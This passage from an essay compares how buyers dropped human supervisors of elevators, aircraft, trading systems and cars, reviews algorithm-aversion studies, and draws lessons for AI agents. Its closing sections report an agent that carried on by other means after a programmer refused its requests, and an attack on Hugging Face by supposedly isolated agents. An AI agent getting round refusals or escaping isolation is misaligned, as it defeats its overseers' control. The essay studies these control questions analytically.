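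| Gain in speed (*g*) | $0.05 | $0 |
| Buyer's share of the loss (*s*) | 100% | 100% |
| Extra serious accidents (*p*) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Loss per accident (*L*) | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Buyer's expected loss (*s* × *p* × *L*) | $0.05 | $5,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Remove the operator | Keep the second pilot |

The elevator's owner can be confident that the operator isn't worth keeping, because the accident rate would have to be nine times higher to change that. The airline can't be as confident about removing the second pilot. If removal caused one extra crash in a million flights, the expected loss would be $1,000 per flight and the airline would still save money, but at one extra crash in about 556,000 flights it would only break even. Measuring a risk that small would take millions of flights with one pilot, so in practice the airline has to rely on simulations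 and on the judgment of regulators and insurers.

The rule best explains differences within an industry, where most other things are equal. Bell replaced its telephone operators first in big cities, where a call often needed two operators. Driverless trucks spread first at large, remote mines, where drivers were especially expensive.

### Cases that the rule explains badly

The rule leaves out the cost of converting an existing system. Under the rule, London would remove its Underground drivers, because their wages are high and driverless metros work well elsewhere, but the conversion would take decades to pay for itself. AT&T also waited a long time for a large saving from automatic switching, because the change affected almost everything else the company did. Adding conversion costs to the rule would fix this, although a buyer may not know those costs until the work is well under way.

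The rule also depends on buyers knowing their risks. Knight Capital bore most of its own loss, yet it had no automatic stop on the system that failed. An advertiser who trusts the platform's report may pay for sales that would have happened anyway and never realize the money was wasted.

Drivers using Autopilot also fit the rule poorly. The driver is the buyer, the supervisor and one of the people most likely to get hurt, so *s* is high, yet many drivers stopped watching the road. The rule treats supervision as either present or absent, but it can fade while the driver is still in the seat.

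The rule fits the Citation owners who flew without a second pilot only if we guess how they saw the risk and the benefit, and choose the guess to suit the rule. Almost any choice fits if we can pick *p* and *g* afterwards, so a fit supports the rule only where someone has measured them or at least knows which way they differ.

### Unready machines, regulation, unions and closed routes

Often the machine wasn't good enough yet, which accounts for most of the wait for self-service elevators in busy offices, for GM's and Tesla's retreats from automation, and probably for much of companies' caution with AI agents in 2025. This is probably the best overall explanation of timing, and it fits the rule, since an unready machine has a high *p*. But it can't explain why some US airlines kept a third crew member on jets that regulators had approved for a crew of two.

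Regulation is the main reason airlines still have a second pilot. It explains much less about why elevator operators lasted. New York's 1938 code already let automatic elevators run without an operator, yet many operators kept their jobs until the 1950s. In trading, regulators required automatic limits but did not make firms go back to approving each order by hand.

Unions delayed the removal of supervisors in several industries and often won better terms for the workers. Few if any of the cases here show a union alone keeping a supervisor permanently after the employer had a working and affordable replacement. In London, which may look like an exception, the cost of conversion is enough to explain why the supervisor stayed.

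Control over the surroundings matters more. Elevators, fenced robots, metros and mine trucks all work in places where the owner can control what gets in the machine's way. A history of automation on LSE's business blog describes something similar in gunmaking. Skilled workers had to adjust each part to fit until manufacturers learned, over decades, to make parts to a standard size. Standard parts made assembly much easier to automate.

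However, trading and advertising software runs unattended in markets full of strangers, and Waymo's cars drive on public streets. A fence reduces *p*, but Waymo did so mostly by building a better driver, and a spending cap reduces *L* instead. Controlled surroundings are therefore better understood as one way to make removing the supervisor worthwhile than as an alternative to the rule.

### Do people distrust algorithms?

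Another possible explanation is that people don't trust machines to make decisions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. Participants predicted either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine a cash bonus. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for states.

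In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's results, the person's, both or neither. Participants who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Most of those who saw both had seen the model outperform the person, but even they chose the model less often than participants who hadn't seen its results. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

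The participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made bigger mistakes, though they didn't object to algorithms in general. They also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger among people it might replace. That would help explain why pilots and train drivers objected, but not why the companies that employ them hesitated.

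Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then tried giving people some control over a model's forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people forecast students' test scores, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

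In the second experiment, which had 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts and 70% chose it when they could. The amount of control hardly mattered, since 71% chose the model when they could move a forecast by 10 percentiles and 68% did when they could move it by only two.

In a third experiment, 818 participants learned how accurate their first set of forecasts had been and then chose a method for the next set. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had less reason to doubt their own ability, which may explain part of the gap.

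This is a little worrying as evidence about AI, because it suggests that a small amount of control can make people comfortable with a machine even if that control barely protects them, and that some of them then give up the control as well. People also want control over forecasts made by other people. The share of participants who chose to use another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them.

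*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people and a different task, predicting bicycle rentals. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 73.9% used it if they could adjust it and 51.1% if they couldn't. Showing people how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) offered 292 people forecasts from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants picked the algorithm 66% of the time even when they couldn't change its forecasts, and seven percentage points more often when they could. But their changes made the forecasts less accurate, and they were less likely to correct the worst forecasts than the better ones. They got no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn.

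The evidence for general distrust is weaker. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found none when people evaluated answers to economic questions. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined two decades of experiments on 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly worse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the gap had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The gap was larger in areas such as transportation and public safety.

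*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review covering 82,078 people, found that they tended to prefer AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the decision didn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human.

Distrust of this kind seems too weak to have kept supervisors in place for decades, except perhaps in transport. Most of the buyers were also companies, and a person playing for a small bonus is a poor guide to how an airline's board decides. Employees who appear to distrust an algorithm may be protecting their own positions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which workers overrule an algorithm partly to show their skill, because someone who never overrules it may struggle to justify keeping the job.

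People say they want to stay in charge of AI agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses. In written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. But the survey didn't require participants to approve an agent's actions as it worked, and many Claude Code users who had to do this turned the approval requests off.

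### Mindell's case for a mix of human and machine

David Mindell, an MIT historian of engineering who has also built undersea robots, argues that full autonomy is the wrong thing to expect. He bases this on experience rather than first principles, saying "There are 40 years' worth of examples" (Dizikes, 2015, *Should cars be fully driverless?*). The examples come mainly from the deep sea, space and aviation. In each field, engineers promised fully automated vehicles, but the most advanced vehicles in use still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the system.

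In the Apollo programme, some engineers imagined a spacecraft with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The astronauts instead got controls that let them choose how much the computer did. Neil Armstrong switched the computer to a less automated mode to land Apollo 11, Mindell explained in a talk at Google about the book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. He did not turn it off and land by hand, as a popular story has it. Soviet spacecraft of the time were more automated and left their crews less to do, even though their computers were simpler.

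Mindell calls the ideal a "perfect five" on a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). People can move such a system up or down the scale as the situation requires. He considers it harder to build than a fully autonomous system, and more rewarding. In the talk, he also mentioned airlines that were moving away from automatic landing towards displays that guide pilots as they land by hand.

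Several of the cases here count against this as a general law. Elevators and telephone exchanges went almost to 10 and stayed there. The use of driverless metros and mine trucks has grown for years. In 2015 Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, partly because people would be uncomfortable handing control to "a big, opaque corporation". Waymo's passengers now do so hundreds of thousands of times a week, and pay extra for it. The prediction looks much weaker than it did, though it hasn't failed outright, since many Tesla owners pay for a supervised system.

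Mindell can answer, correctly, that all these machines still have what he calls a "wrapper of human control". People set an elevator's limits, watch metros from a control room and answer queries sent by Waymo's cars. His advice to ask where the people are and what they are doing is useful. But a washing machine has such a wrapper too, and if that is enough to confirm his argument, no machine that anyone would buy could count against it.

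His choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. A deep-sea expedition is expensive, its task changes as scientists find things, and an operator's wage is a small part of the budget. The rule predicts that the buyer will keep people closely involved. It predicts the opposite for a machine that makes the same short trip hundreds of times a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They think few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that in those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate only the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. They disagree with Mindell about chess. Mindell said in a 2017 interview with Robohub that the strongest players were often combinations of human and machine, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the human in such a team can now do little better than defer to the program. The mix of human and machine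 that works best at one stage may therefore not remain the best.

### From older machines to AI agents

Any lesson for AI has to allow for the fact that these cases are not a random sample. Many are well documented because of a strike, a crash or an expensive failure. They leave out most of the unremarkable machines that run alone and all the machines that never found a buyer, so a percentage calculated from the rows of the table would be meaningless. Bessen's count of occupations avoids some of this problem because it started from a complete census list, but it measured jobs that disappeared, not supervision that buyers gave up.

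The cases turned out very differently from one another, so the way they were selected hasn't simply favoured one answer. Selection also distorts comparisons within an industry less, such as the one between cities and towns in the telephone operator case. These points are a reasonable defence of the rule, but they don't support any claim about how often buyers keep supervisors.

**Earlier machines had goals fixed by their designers.** No elevator was sold with the goal of "improving the building", for example. Buyers had no chance to reject open-ended goals like this, so the older record provides almost no evidence on whether they would. The main exception is advertising, where buyers quite readily accepted the goal of maximising sales but still set a budget.

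Companies have long given open-ended goals to people, and they might well treat an agent the same way. A sales manager may be told to increase revenue, with a spending limit, an annual audit and a boss as controls. But an agent may not share the manager's fear of losing the job or going to prison, or the manager's usual ability to tell when an instruction would have results its author never intended. The advertising software could also take only a narrow range of actions, while a general agent can write programs, send messages and spend money.

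**Supervisors could usually understand the machine.** An elevator operator could recognize a stuck door, but a person watching an AI agent may not be able to tell a mistake from a clever shortcut. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Mindell describes the engineer James Kinsey's work on undersea robots that made some of their own decisions. If one suddenly headed southwest, the people monitoring it couldn't tell whether it had malfunctioned or was following its program. Knight's staff also watched a machine they didn't understand, and the Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed.

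When the stakes are high, buyers may also avoid machines they can't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason.

They also give an example that points the other way. Hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. The hospitals had bought a tool whose main flaw they couldn't easily see. Understanding the machine matters less for a hard limit, though, because a spending cap works even if no one knows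 what causes the machine to spend.

**The damage was limited.** Knight could lose its capital, and an airliner crash could kill everyone aboard and people on the ground. An industry can survive such accidents and learn from them. Some writers on AI risk fear much larger losses, and the buyer would bear a smaller share of those because it can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its share is at most 2%, however strict the law on compensation. Under the rule, it would then drop a supervisor whom society would badly want it to keep.

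Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, writing that the eventual bankruptcy of a careless company is little consolation if the company is powerful enough to "take down civilization with it". They propose stopping any one company or system from becoming that powerful. That may be a good policy, but buyers won't bring it about by looking after their own interests.

**The limits held partly because the machines didn't look for ways round them.** An elevator only moves within its shaft. AI agents can look for another route when something blocks them, and are useful partly because they do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who refused an agent's requests and then watched it carry on by other means. This is probably the most important difference, because Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends more on limits than on constant supervision.

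The older cases do offer some evidence of how well limits work when people try to get round them. Tesla drivers nudged the wheel to silence the attention check. Traders found brokers who would send their orders unchecked. Kenji Urada climbed the fence that would have cut the robot's power. These limits did much worse than limits that only had to hold a machine in place, and they are probably a better guide to how well an agent's limits will work.

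Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computer security has long had methods for dealing with determined intruders. An agent with no password for a database can't delete it just because it has that goal. They also don't expect AI systems to become much more capable than people who have AI to help them, so defenders should be able to keep up. The attack on Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents is evidence that companies don't yet apply these methods reliably, even to agents they are testing. Better engineering might fix that. But if agents become much better at finding security gaps than people and their tools are at closing them, a century of safe elevators will be very little reason to trust autonomous agents.
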